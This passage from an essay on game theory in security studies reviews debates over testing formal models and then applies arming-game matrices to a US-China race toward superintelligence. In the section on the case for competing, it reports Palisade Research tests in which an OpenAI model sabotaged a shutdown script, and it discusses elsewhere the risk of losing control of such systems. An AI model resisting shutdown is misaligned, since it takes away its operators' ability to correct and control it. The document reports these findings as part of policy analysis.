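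The single scale rests on a strong assumption, that each group likes an option less the further it is from the group's own position. The army at the beginning of this section doesn't fit this assumption, because it wanted a full programme but preferred a treaty to a modest programme. In the equal-salience case, such an army would join the foreign ministry, and together they would defeat the forecast outcome, 20, by 80 to 40. The specialist answered every question correctly, but the forecast was wrong because nobody had asked the army for its second choice.

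Options that nobody has listed are harder to recover. An analyst who had asked the Air Force about air strikes during the first week of the missile crisis would have heard only about a massive one, because its planners had prepared no other. Civilians found the option of a smaller strike by asking what "mobile" meant. The word had a settled meaning in the Air Force that differed from how the president's advisers understood it, and a number on a scale would have hidden the difference. A good interviewer might have caught it, but only by talking to people at length about their work, as an area specialist does, rather than by collecting figures from them.

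Routines can also make a correctly forecast choice impossible to carry out. In July 1914 Russia's leaders could discuss no mobilisation, partial mobilisation against Austria alone, or full mobilisation, which would also threaten Germany. An analyst might have placed these options at 0, 50 and 100 on a scale and correctly found that most of the weight favoured 50. According to Allison, the army had no workable procedure for partial mobilisation, so the tsar could choose only 0 or 100.

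## Checking the model against cases and forecasts

Every model leaves things out, so a critic who objects to an omission has to show that it leads to wrong answers. In 1999, scholars debated in *International Security* whether formal models of war and peace had produced correct answers. Walt, a realist but not a modeller, judged the models by their precision and logical consistency, their originality, and the evidence for them. He cared most about originality and evidence, because a roughly accurate theory with loose ends can be far more useful than one that is consistent but false.

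Walt credited the modellers with consistency. Powell, for example, had shown that the more resolute state does not always prevail in a nuclear crisis, contrary to a widely held belief. But Walt thought most recent models just restated other people's ideas in mathematics. Deterrence theory, he noted, had grown out of Bernard Brodie's historical reflections and Albert Wohlstetter's study of where to base American bombers, rather than from game theory.

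Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, replied that consistency has to come first. Anything follows from a contradiction, so no evidence can count against a theory that contains one. They found a contradiction in Waltz, who wrote that states face a Prisoner's Dilemma and also that politics among the European great powers tended towards a zero-sum game. Rivals can cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but not in a two-player zero-sum game, so two realists could draw opposite conclusions about cooperation from the same book. Walt had noticed a different contradiction in Waltz and thought the theory deserved its influence anyway. Perhaps it does, but nobody can test what it implies about cooperation without deciding which game Waltz meant.

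Explicit assumptions also make mistakes easier to find. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow admit that they and a colleague published a surprising equilibrium that resulted from a mathematical error. They had written out every assumption, so the error came to light and nobody disputed it.

### The cost of war and the advantage of attacking

Powell, in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, compares formal models to accounting standards, which help people inside and outside a firm see its true position. He gives an example from his own model of relative gains, in which the cost of fighting determines whether states cooperate. Walt had called this cost "essentially identical" to the offence-defence balance, Jervis's question of whether attack or defence has the advantage. Powell checked the claim by writing both ideas as formulas.

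A state wins with probability *pA* if it attacks and *pD* if its rival attacks. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and fighting subtracts *c* from the payoff in either case.

- Attacking is worth *pA*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *pA*)(−*c*) = *pA* − *c*.
- Being attacked is worth *pD* − *c*.

The advantage of attacking is the difference between the two, *pA* − *pD*. The cost *c* cancels, so a costlier war does not change the advantage.

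Suppose that *pA* is 0.6, *pD* is 0.4, and a peaceful settlement is worth 0.45. If war costs 0.1, attacking is worth 0.5 and being attacked is worth 0.3, so the state prefers attacking to settling. If war costs 0.3, attacking is worth 0.3 and being attacked is worth 0.1. The state now prefers to settle, but if it is sure its rival is about to attack, it still gains 0.2 by striking first. A higher cost of war can therefore give both sides a reason to settle without reducing what either gains by striking first when it expects an attack. An analyst who treats the cost of war and the advantage of attacking as the same thing will miss this.

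The result depends on the definition of the balance. Powell shows that it still holds if attackers and defenders bear different costs, provided both costs rise by the same amount. He accepts that someone could define the balance to include the cost of fighting, and objects only that Walt did not state his definition. The formulas don't supply *pA*, so it has to be estimated, and the generals of 1914 got it badly wrong.

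Powell also noticed that Mearsheimer, in an article from the mid-1990s, derived the pursuit of maximum relative power from realism's five assumptions, then admitted in a footnote that some realists disagree. Powell asks how they could disagree if the conclusion followed from assumptions they share. The derivation needs a further assumption, which the arming game supplies by assigning a payoff of 4 to arming alone.

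### Tests that a model could fail

Walt counted 89 articles containing formal models in four leading journals between 1989 and 1998, of which 35, or about 40 per cent, contained systematic empirical tests. He concluded that testing was not central to the modellers' work, while Powell took the same figure as evidence that it was. The figure can't settle the disagreement because neither gave the corresponding share for articles without models. Powell pointed out that Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* and Jervis's article on the security dilemma, which he ranks among the most influential works of their time, contain no systematic tests either.

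Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow add that the theorist and the tester needn't be the same person. Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders are less likely to back down in a crisis because their voters would punish them for it. Walt complained that Fearon hadn't tested this and listed apparent exceptions, such as American concessions to North Korea after it seized the ship *Pueblo* in 1968. But Walt cited in his footnotes a statistical study by two other scholars that supported some of Fearon's predictions.

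The quality of the tests matters more than their number. In *War and Reason* (1992), Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman applied a game with eight possible outcomes to 707 pairings of European states between 1815 and 1970. For most hypotheses, they checked only whether one outcome occurred when, and only when, the model predicted it. Walt objected that this counts some wrong forecasts as right. If the model predicts negotiation and the result is war, the forecast still counts as a success in the table for capitulation, because capitulation was neither predicted nor observed. Someone guessing at random among eight equally likely outcomes would name the right one an eighth of the time, but would be right 78 per cent of the time about whether a given outcome occurred. A statistical test can allow for random guessing, but the table still doesn't show how often the model named the wrong outcome.

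Walt was harder on the book's historical cases. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, France backed down to Britain over a fort on the upper Nile. In the model, a state backs down only if it prefers that to fighting. The book's only direct evidence about French preferences was the foreign minister's statement that "war is preferable to national dishonor", which is the opposite of what the model requires. The minister may well have been bluffing, as Walt says, but then the modellers needed other evidence of what France wanted.

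Their Cyprus case has a worse problem. The model implies that democracies sometimes strike first against dictatorships, for fear that the dictatorship will exploit their reluctance to fight. Turkey, a democracy, held back from using force against Greece in 1967 but used it in 1974, although Greece was under military rule both times. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman explained the difference by saying that the Greek dictatorship had faced constraints "more typical of a democracy". They may have been right about the Greek colonels, but researchers can make the model fit if they are allowed to reclassify a government after seeing what happened.

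Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow reply that the cases were only illustrations and that the statistical tests were the evidence. They also cite tests by two other scholars. Curtis Signorino, whose criticism of the original method Walt had cited, corrected the procedure and found, by their account, that the theory did modestly at worst and well at best. Alastair Smith, who had worked with them on other models, found that it was the only theory of conflict whose predictions beat the null hypothesis, a baseline with no theory. Beating that baseline is a weak test, but apparently the rival theories had failed it. These tests support the model much better than the cases of Fashoda or Cyprus do.

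The other book Walt examined closely, *The Balance of Power* (1989) by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose, is closer to realism's own subject. In their model, a system is fully stable only when one state holds exactly half of all resources. Suppose that A has 40 per cent, B has 35 and C has 25, and that A and B could divide C between them. C can save itself by giving A 10 of its 25 points. A then holds half, so B cannot risk letting A gain more and has to protect C. Wars never happen in this model because threatened states hand over resources instead.

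When the three modellers tested their theory on European alliances between 1870 and 1914, they ruled out a Franco-German alliance because of the quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine. They explained Germany's choice of Austria over a more profitable partner by German mistrust of Russia. Walt rightly called these additions ad hoc, but they are also some of the best evidence in the exchange that an omission matters. The model included power and survival but not specific grievances, which the modellers had to add themselves to get the right alliances.

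Some models can hardly fail a test. In the Stag Hunt, joint restraint and joint arming are both equilibria, so either result fits the game. Walt describes the same problem in a deterrence model by R. Harrison Wagner. In the equilibrium Wagner found, a strong defender retaliates at once and usually prevents a second challenge. Barry O'Neill found another equilibrium in the same model, in which no defender retaliates at first and the second challenge always comes. Modellers can exclude some equilibria with a stricter definition of rational play, but then the forecast depends on the definition. Walt also cites experiments showing that people don't revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so a mathematically sound model of how states learn about a rival's aims can still forecast badly.

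Niou and Ordeshook (1999) called their reply to Walt *Return of the Luddites*. Martin wrote a calmer reply, *The Contributions of Rational Choice* (1999), in which she described herself as a consumer rather than a producer of such work. She counted the methods used in six leading journals and found no sign that modellers were about to take over the field, as Walt had feared they would. In his rejoinder, *A Model Disagreement* (1999), Walt maintained that recent models had produced no powerful new insights, but allowed that they were still valuable. Powell acknowledged that his own article and Walt's were both "exercises in rhetoric", since each author had picked examples to suit his case.

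### Game theorists against role-players

A forecasting contest is harder to skew in this way, because the researcher can give everyone the same conflicts and count the correct answers. Kesten Green (not Philip Green, who attacked the nuclear strategists) ran one in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). He had searched for evidence on how well game theory predicts real conflicts and found almost none. A New Zealand electricity company had told him that its executives once role-played rival managers to see how a new market would work. They disbelieved the result and turned to game theory, which didn't help. The market then behaved as the role-play had predicted.

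Green used real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise. Everyone received a description of the conflict and a list of possible decisions. Students working alone picked the decision they thought most likely. Other students took the parts of the people involved and negotiated in groups, usually for less than an hour. Green treated each group's decision as its forecast. He also e-mailed 558 game theorists, and 21 replied with forecasts.

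In forecasts of six conflicts, game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, students working alone 28 per cent and role-players 64 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for random picks. The game theorists owed much of their lead over the students to a case about a drug company's board, in which 84 per cent of them were right. Nobody represented the company's customers, who were the other party to that conflict, so the board had no opponent to bargain with. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, pointed out that without this case the game theorists scored 28 per cent, about the same as chance, and the role-players 61 per cent. His arithmetic is right, though he was not a neutral judge, since he had collected much of the role-play data himself.

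Other commentators suggested that Green had picked conflicts that don't suit game theory, so he added three of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict and dropped the one about the drug company. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) gives the combined results as percentages of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students alone | Game theorists | Role-players |
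|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's deal with supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel firm's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
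| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in all eight conflicts. When Green took the most common forecast for each conflict, the role-players' was right for seven and the game theorists' for three. Before hearing any results, 77 people with an interest in conflict typically expected game theorists to be right half the time and role-players 40 per cent of the time. Game theorists with less than five years in the field were right slightly more often than the rest.

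The role-players were mostly students with no special knowledge of the disputes, and they read the same descriptions as the game theorists, so a lack of local knowledge can't explain the gap between the two groups. Nobody told the role-players what each outcome was worth. They found out what they would accept by arguing with people who wanted something else. This suggests that the game theorists misjudged either what the parties wanted or how they would respond to one another, though we can't tell which from the contest.

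The most serious objection is that the game theorists Green tested may not have used game theory. He asked them how they had reached their forecasts, and five economics students rated the answers from 0 to 10 for signs that the writer had applied game theory, giving an average of 2.2. Forecasts that showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48 per cent of the time and the others 33 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Green concedes that he has no evidence that anyone built a formal model, but replies that the experts knew what he was testing and would presumably have built one if they had thought it would help. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, so the results are a good reason to be cautious about an expert's quick opinion, but they are weak evidence about a model built over several weeks with help from people who know the country.

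According to the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), Gary Bolton objected that researchers need game theory to design the role-plays. Like a modeller, whoever writes a role-play must decide who the players are and what each knows. But the role-play doesn't need payoffs or an equilibrium, which are what critics of the realist matrix mostly object to.

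A realist has better grounds for complaint, because only one of the eight conflicts was between states. In that case, Iraq and Syria were both massing troops on their border after Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates. Six of the eight game theorists who tried it forecast the outcome correctly, as did nine of the ten role-play groups. With so few forecasts, the difference between the two methods means very little. Students working alone also did far better here than in most of the other disputes, so the case may have been easy. Green's results are a good reason to try a role-play before trusting a matrix, but they hardly test realism.

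*Models-As-Fables* (2020) raises a doubt about checking models against cases and forecasts. It argues that political scientists say they use models to make predictions and then test them, but don't actually use them that way. If a model is more like a fable, readers can learn from it even if it forecasts nothing. That is a good defence of Schelling's householder and burglar, but it doesn't help an analyst who has used the arming game to predict what two governments will do.

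### The CIA's 90 per cent

Bueno de Mesquita's method has a much better reputation. It calculates a forecast from specialists' estimates of each group's position, influence and interest in an issue. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow quote Stanley Feder of the CIA, who wrote that the agency found it "accurate about 90 percent of the time". Feder also reported that when the model's forecasts differed from those of the intelligence analysts, who had usually supplied its data, the model's were right every time. Bueno de Mesquita also published some forecasts well in advance, including one of who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, made five years before Khomeini died.

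The disagreements are the most impressive part of this record, because if a model beats the people who supplied its inputs, the calculation must be adding something they could not work out. The 90 per cent is less impressive, because Feder also reports that the agency's traditional analyses were accurate about 90 per cent of the time. He thought the model's advantage lay in precision, since it hit the bull's eye about twice as often. If the model won every disagreement, the two methods could have the same success rate only if they rarely disagreed or if Feder was counting different sets of forecasts. An analyst would also want to know how close a forecast had to be to count as accurate, and who decided.

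Later work on the European Union compared such models with simpler ones. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and their colleagues interviewed specialists about dozens of proposed European laws and used the answers to test a range of models, including one based on Bueno de Mesquita's. Christopher Achen found that a plain weighted average of the players' positions did about as well as the best of the elaborate bargaining models and better than models built on the EU's formal voting rules.

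The example of three ministries deciding on an arms programme shows one reason an average might hold up well. A small cut in the specialist's estimate of how much the army cares moved the weighted median from 100 to 20, but it moves the weighted average only from 60 to 54. The average is therefore much less sensitive to a small mistake in an interview, though it can't be used to predict which programme the cabinet will choose if none on offer lies near 54.

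Green tried another simple method for his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. He asked experts to list similar past conflicts and forecast from how those had ended. They were right 45 per cent of the time, worse than the role-players but much better than experts using unaided judgement. The method is close to what a classical realist already does, except that the expert has to write the comparisons down.

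### Three checks

An analyst can check a realist matrix in these ways before relying on it.

1. *See whether the result survives plausible changes in the payoffs.* Suppose that A is in a Stag Hunt and thinks B is 60 per cent likely to show restraint. Restraint is worth 2.8 to A and arming 2.6, so the model says that A will restrain itself. But A will arm if being caught unarmed is worth less than 0.5 to it instead of 1, or if arming alone is worth more than about 3.3 instead of 3. Nobody can measure a government's preferences that finely, so the forecast is not safe.

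2. *Fix the payoffs before the outcome is known.* There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes without ties. If both states share the same ranking, joint arming is an equilibrium in 12 of them, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Deadlock. Anyone who chooses a ranking after seeing an arms race can therefore find one that fits. For a future decision, the analyst can write down the payoffs, their source and the date. For a past one, it helps to get them from documents written before the decision, or from a specialist who hasn't been told which theory is being tested.

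3. *Compare the forecast with a simpler method.* The rival might be chance, a guess that governments will do what they did last year, a few similar cases, or a plain average of what each ministry wants. The same comparison can test an omission. The analyst runs the model on a set of past decisions with and without a moral penalty, say, or with a specialist's estimates in place of equal weights, and sees which version is right more often. If the two versions do equally well, the critic was right that the model left something out, but for those decisions it didn't matter.

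## Worked case: the race to superintelligence

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Others want to go further and build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Their argument is the arming game with "race" in place of "arm" and "pause" in place of "restrain". They conclude that the United States should race whether China races or pauses. Several researchers have written this argument as a matrix, but they disagree about which game it is.

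### Four models of the same race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants the racers' own assumptions that states are rational, well informed and put survival first, and that the first to build superintelligence gets a military advantage decisive enough to undo a rival's nuclear deterrent. It argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival about to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's army could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over a rival, which would make a coup much easier. Each state should therefore prefer joint restraint to racing alone, which makes the game a Stag Hunt.

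Their printed table gives each side 10 for joint cooperation and 0, 1 or 2 for every other outcome. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, cooperation is the best choice whatever the rival does. The game is a Stag Hunt only if the column player's payoff is listed first, which is presumably what they meant. On that reading, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will pause too.

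An example in the same paper gives a much higher threshold. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers these two outcomes equally bad. A state that cares only about survival will build, and would pause only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint. Both cases are Stag Hunts, so an analyst who knows only that the race is a Stag Hunt can't tell whether to recommend racing.

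The example also leaves out morality, because it counts Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad for the United States. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the atomic bomb, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. If the whole 20 per cent is a risk of domination, a government that considers extinction more than twice as bad as domination should pause, which is the opposite of what the example recommends.

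*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after including risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

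Repetition makes things worse here, although it made restraint possible in the arming game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, identify a relevant difference, which is that AGI arrives only once and ends the game, so nobody can punish the winner in a later round. In their model, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, so governments that think it is close have less reason to be patient. Suppose that accelerating is worth 1 more than caution in the round when AGI arrives, while caution is worth 0.25 more in each earlier round. Joint caution is then stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 20 per cent.

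Abraham and her colleagues also show how a shared risk changes the game when the countries choose only once. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 and second 2, and a cautious country has a one-in-four chance of beating an accelerating one. If the other country is cautious, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. Accelerating also imposes a loss on both countries. If the loss to each is below 2, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is above 2, joint caution is an equilibrium alongside joint acceleration.

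In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which would harm everyone. Their answer depends on how bad losing control would be, how much the winner gains, and how far ahead one state is.

| Model | Players | Assumed aims | Order of payoffs | Result |
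|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | The United States and China | Survival first | Joint restraint above racing alone | Stag Hunt |
| Root | The United States and China | Growth, with military threats added later | Sabotage is best whatever the rival does | Mutual sabotage, unless cumulative risks are large enough |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two identical countries | The rewards of finishing first, less a shared risk | Accelerating alone above joint caution if the risk is small, below it if the risk is large | Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt |
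| Roussel and colleagues | Two states, one possibly ahead | Survival, prosperity and position | Varies with the cost of losing control and the gap between the states | Both race, both pause, either of these depending on trust, or only the state behind races |

### A loss that both sides share

The arming game can reproduce most of this disagreement with two extra numbers. Let *d* be the loss both states suffer if either races, and *e* the further loss both suffer if the other races too. Each is the added chance of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be.

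| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1 − *d*, 4 − *d* |
| **A races** | 4 − *d*, 1 − *d* | 2 − *d* − *e*, 2 − *d* − *e* |

If B pauses, A gains 1 by racing but loses *d*. If B races, A again gains 1 by racing but loses only *e*, because B's racing has already imposed *d* on both.

| | *e* below 1 | *e* above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ***d* below 1** | Prisoner's Dilemma: both race | Chicken: each wants to race while the other pauses |
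| ***d* above 1** | Stag Hunt: both race or both pause, depending on trust | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |

The Stag Hunts of earlier sections required peaceful states, but a large enough *d* produces this one even between states that want superiority. Both players still value an advantage over their rival at 4, but they pause because the advantage comes with a danger to themselves. Katzke and Futerman reach the same game by assuming that states seek only security.

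If *p* is the chance that B pauses, A should pause when *pd* + (1 − *p*)*e* is at least 1. If *e* is zero, *p* must be at least 1/*d*, which is 50 per cent when *d* is 2 and 10 per cent when *d* is 10. A large shared loss can therefore justify a pause even when A thinks B will probably race. But if A is certain that B will race, *d* no longer matters, and A should pause only if *e* is at least 1.

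Most of the argument about AI risk concerns *d*. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before a state would rather pause alongside a paused rival than win. A 10 per cent chance is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 per cent chance if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't matter how bad losing would be, because a state whose rival has paused isn't about to lose. One commenter objected that a leader might value winning very highly, because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death.

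The post assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, which keeps *e* at zero. A reply under it points out that if the loser's system could cause one too, pausing might be the only equilibrium. Abraham and her colleagues also set the shared cost at the same level whether one country accelerates or both do, and say that relaxing this assumption would change the game. The cost might be higher when both accelerate, because countries may take fewer precautions when racing each other, and two dangerous systems give two chances of an accident. But if the leader's project is already likely to end in disaster, a second project can't add much risk.

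The model by Roussel and colleagues can quantify both losses. Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty. If both race, the chance of losing control is 15 per cent. If only one races, it finishes first about 82 per cent of the time, so the chance is 0.82 × 0.15, or about 12.3 per cent. The first racer therefore adds 12.3 percentage points of risk and the second only 2.7. By the model's formulas, a state should pause against a paused rival if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but against a racing rival only if it is at least 8.9 times as bad.

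The second result depends on what "pause" means. In this model, a paused state still has an 18 per cent chance of finishing first against a racer, and if it does, it builds superintelligence safely. If pausing meant stopping work altogether, the racer would always win, and the risk would be 15 per cent whether one state raced or two. *e* would then be zero, and pausing would never be the best reply to a racer. The model therefore supports slow, careful development against a racing rival better than it supports a real moratorium.

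The result changes again when one state is ahead. Suppose that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Two evenly matched states are then in a Stag Hunt. But if one is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, whatever the other does. The leader is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to risk an accident, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it takes risks.

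The gain of 1 from racing may also be too high. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI won't enable a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender can use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect them from networks, and the attacker can't rehearse. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that leads in AI don't last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. If racing gains a state only 0.2, any *d* above 0.2 turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

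Arbel and Tokson admit that a self-improving system could make a lead last, though they doubt it would. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, notes that leaders act on what they believe the technology can do. A government that wrongly expects a decisive advantage will still race for one, and its rival may attack to keep it from gaining one.

In practice, the states' behaviour looks more like a race than a pause. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up despite acknowledging a risk of global catastrophe, when investors usually wait if a technology is very uncertain. Tan models the race as a game of pre-emption, in which the fear that the other side will move first outweighs the value of waiting.

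### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of ending the race. When the race ended, the player in front won 100 units of experimental money, or each player won 50 if they tied.

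Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback in which a player who won or tied lost everything. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent didn't choose unsafe development significantly less often than those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of willingness to take risks didn't predict players' choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the rival's last move mattered most. When the two were level and a player had just chosen safe development, the odds of that player choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. When both had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move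 were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, though this was statistically significant only in the version that also included the player's first move.

The rules help to explain why the size of the risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from half the prize, for a total of 59. One unsafe choice raises the total to 110.4, because the player wins the whole prize. Even in the riskiest group, that choice adds only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so the expected total is about 99. If both players always choose unsafe development, each can expect only about 7. At that risk level, the game is much like a Prisoner's Dilemma.

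The experiment is some evidence that people respond more to a rival than to a danger, even when the danger is large. But a player's carelessness could hurt only that player, so the experiment doesn't test the shared loss that is supposed to turn an AI race into a Stag Hunt.

### The case for competing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can and deny China the means to keep up. They think the two countries want incompatible world orders and that China intends to change the present one, by force if necessary, starting with Taiwan. Following the strategist Colin Gray closely, they believe arms races arise from political conflict, so removing the weapons would not end the conflict.

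They expect China to cheat on any agreement. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies had to obey it. China also trails in advanced models and the chips to run them, so the United States would give up more by pausing. This matches the case in which the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, and it gives Americans a good reason to distrust a Chinese proposal for joint restraint.

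Their recommendation follows from the matrix if *p* is low and *e* is small. If A thinks B is only 5 per cent likely to honour a pause, and *e* is zero, A should race unless *d* is above 20. To favour a pause, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent would have to think it more than 200 times as bad as the gain from racing is good. Many people think human extinction would be that bad, but an official who expects a lesser catastrophe may reasonably disagree.

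If *e* is above 1, Chinese cheating no longer justifies an American race, because A does better to pause even when B races. Dodge and Hochberg don't address this possibility, although they cite evidence that bears on it. In tests by Palisade Research, an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. (Dodge and Hochberg say that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing these figures.) They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important. But an American system that resists its operators is dangerous to Americans too, and building it faster doesn't remove that danger.

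Their historical argument is weaker than it looks. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and the other powers knew about it but lacked the will to respond. Enforcing an AI agreement would demand less. The United States could answer a Chinese violation by resuming a race that many of its companies and officials already want to run, without having to invade anyone.

Dodge and Hochberg instead propose keeping the relevant chips, tools and skilled people out of China, which they think could preserve an American advantage for five to ten years. A two-option matrix leaves out this strategy. The strategy could make the leader secure enough to pause, but it could also make the laggard more willing to take risks, and it might provoke the sabotage in Root's model.

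### What the two governments say they want

The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance", which fits a payoff of 4 for racing alone. Arbel and Tokson also quote Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He comes close to saying that *d* and *e* are below 1, although he was talking about military AI in general, not superintelligence. In the same month as the American plan, China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation.

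In autumn 2026 the two presidents talked about it directly. After their September summit in Washington, the governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI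 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these commitments would stop either country from building superintelligence. A government can keep humans in charge of its missiles and race as hard as before. A state that wanted superiority could also have said everything that Trump and Xi said, so the talks alone should change an analyst's estimate of *p* very little. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute over chips was still unresolved. The restrictions required more sacrifice from Washington than the talks did, and they suggested that it wanted superiority, but a government that was merely afraid of China might have imposed them too.

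The importance of this uncertainty about aims depends on the shared loss, *d*. When *d* is 3, a state prefers racing alone to a joint pause only if it values racing alone at more than 6 before subtracting the loss. Even a government that values dominance at 5 should therefore pause if its rival does. When *d* is 1.2, the same government should race. Leaving out aims is therefore a serious omission if the danger is moderate and a much less serious one if the danger is very large.

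Each government's beliefs about the danger matter more. Abraham and her colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks in the same way. Suppose instead that A puts *d* at 3 and B puts it at 0.5, while both put *e* at zero. B will race whatever A does. A knows this, so it should race too, although it expects a terrible result. Neither a treaty nor a better understanding of B's ambitions would help until B changed its estimate.

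Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater. They cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to share safety test results. Trump rescinded that order soon after he returned to office, as Arbel and Tokson point out, so the evidence on governments is more mixed than the list suggests.

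A could try to change B's mind by showing it what has gone wrong in A's own laboratories, perhaps through the new channel for AI incidents. But warnings alone won't convince a suspicious rival, since a state that is behind has an obvious reason to exaggerate the danger so that the leader slows down. Test results that B's engineers can reproduce would be more persuasive.

### Firms and inspectors

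The players in all four models are states. Abraham and her colleagues say they ignore firms' tactics and assume that countries guide the choice. Yet private companies build the leading American systems. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, a capability that Dodge and Hochberg judge to be beyond what states can achieve.

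A firm's payoffs can differ from its country's. Suppose *d* is 3 for the United States, but a company's owners would bear only a quarter of that loss, because bankruptcy would limit what they had to pay. They gain 1 by racing and lose 0.75, so they race even if every rival pauses. The country is in a Stag Hunt and its companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. (This holds for a disaster that the owners could survive. Extinction would cost them everything too.)

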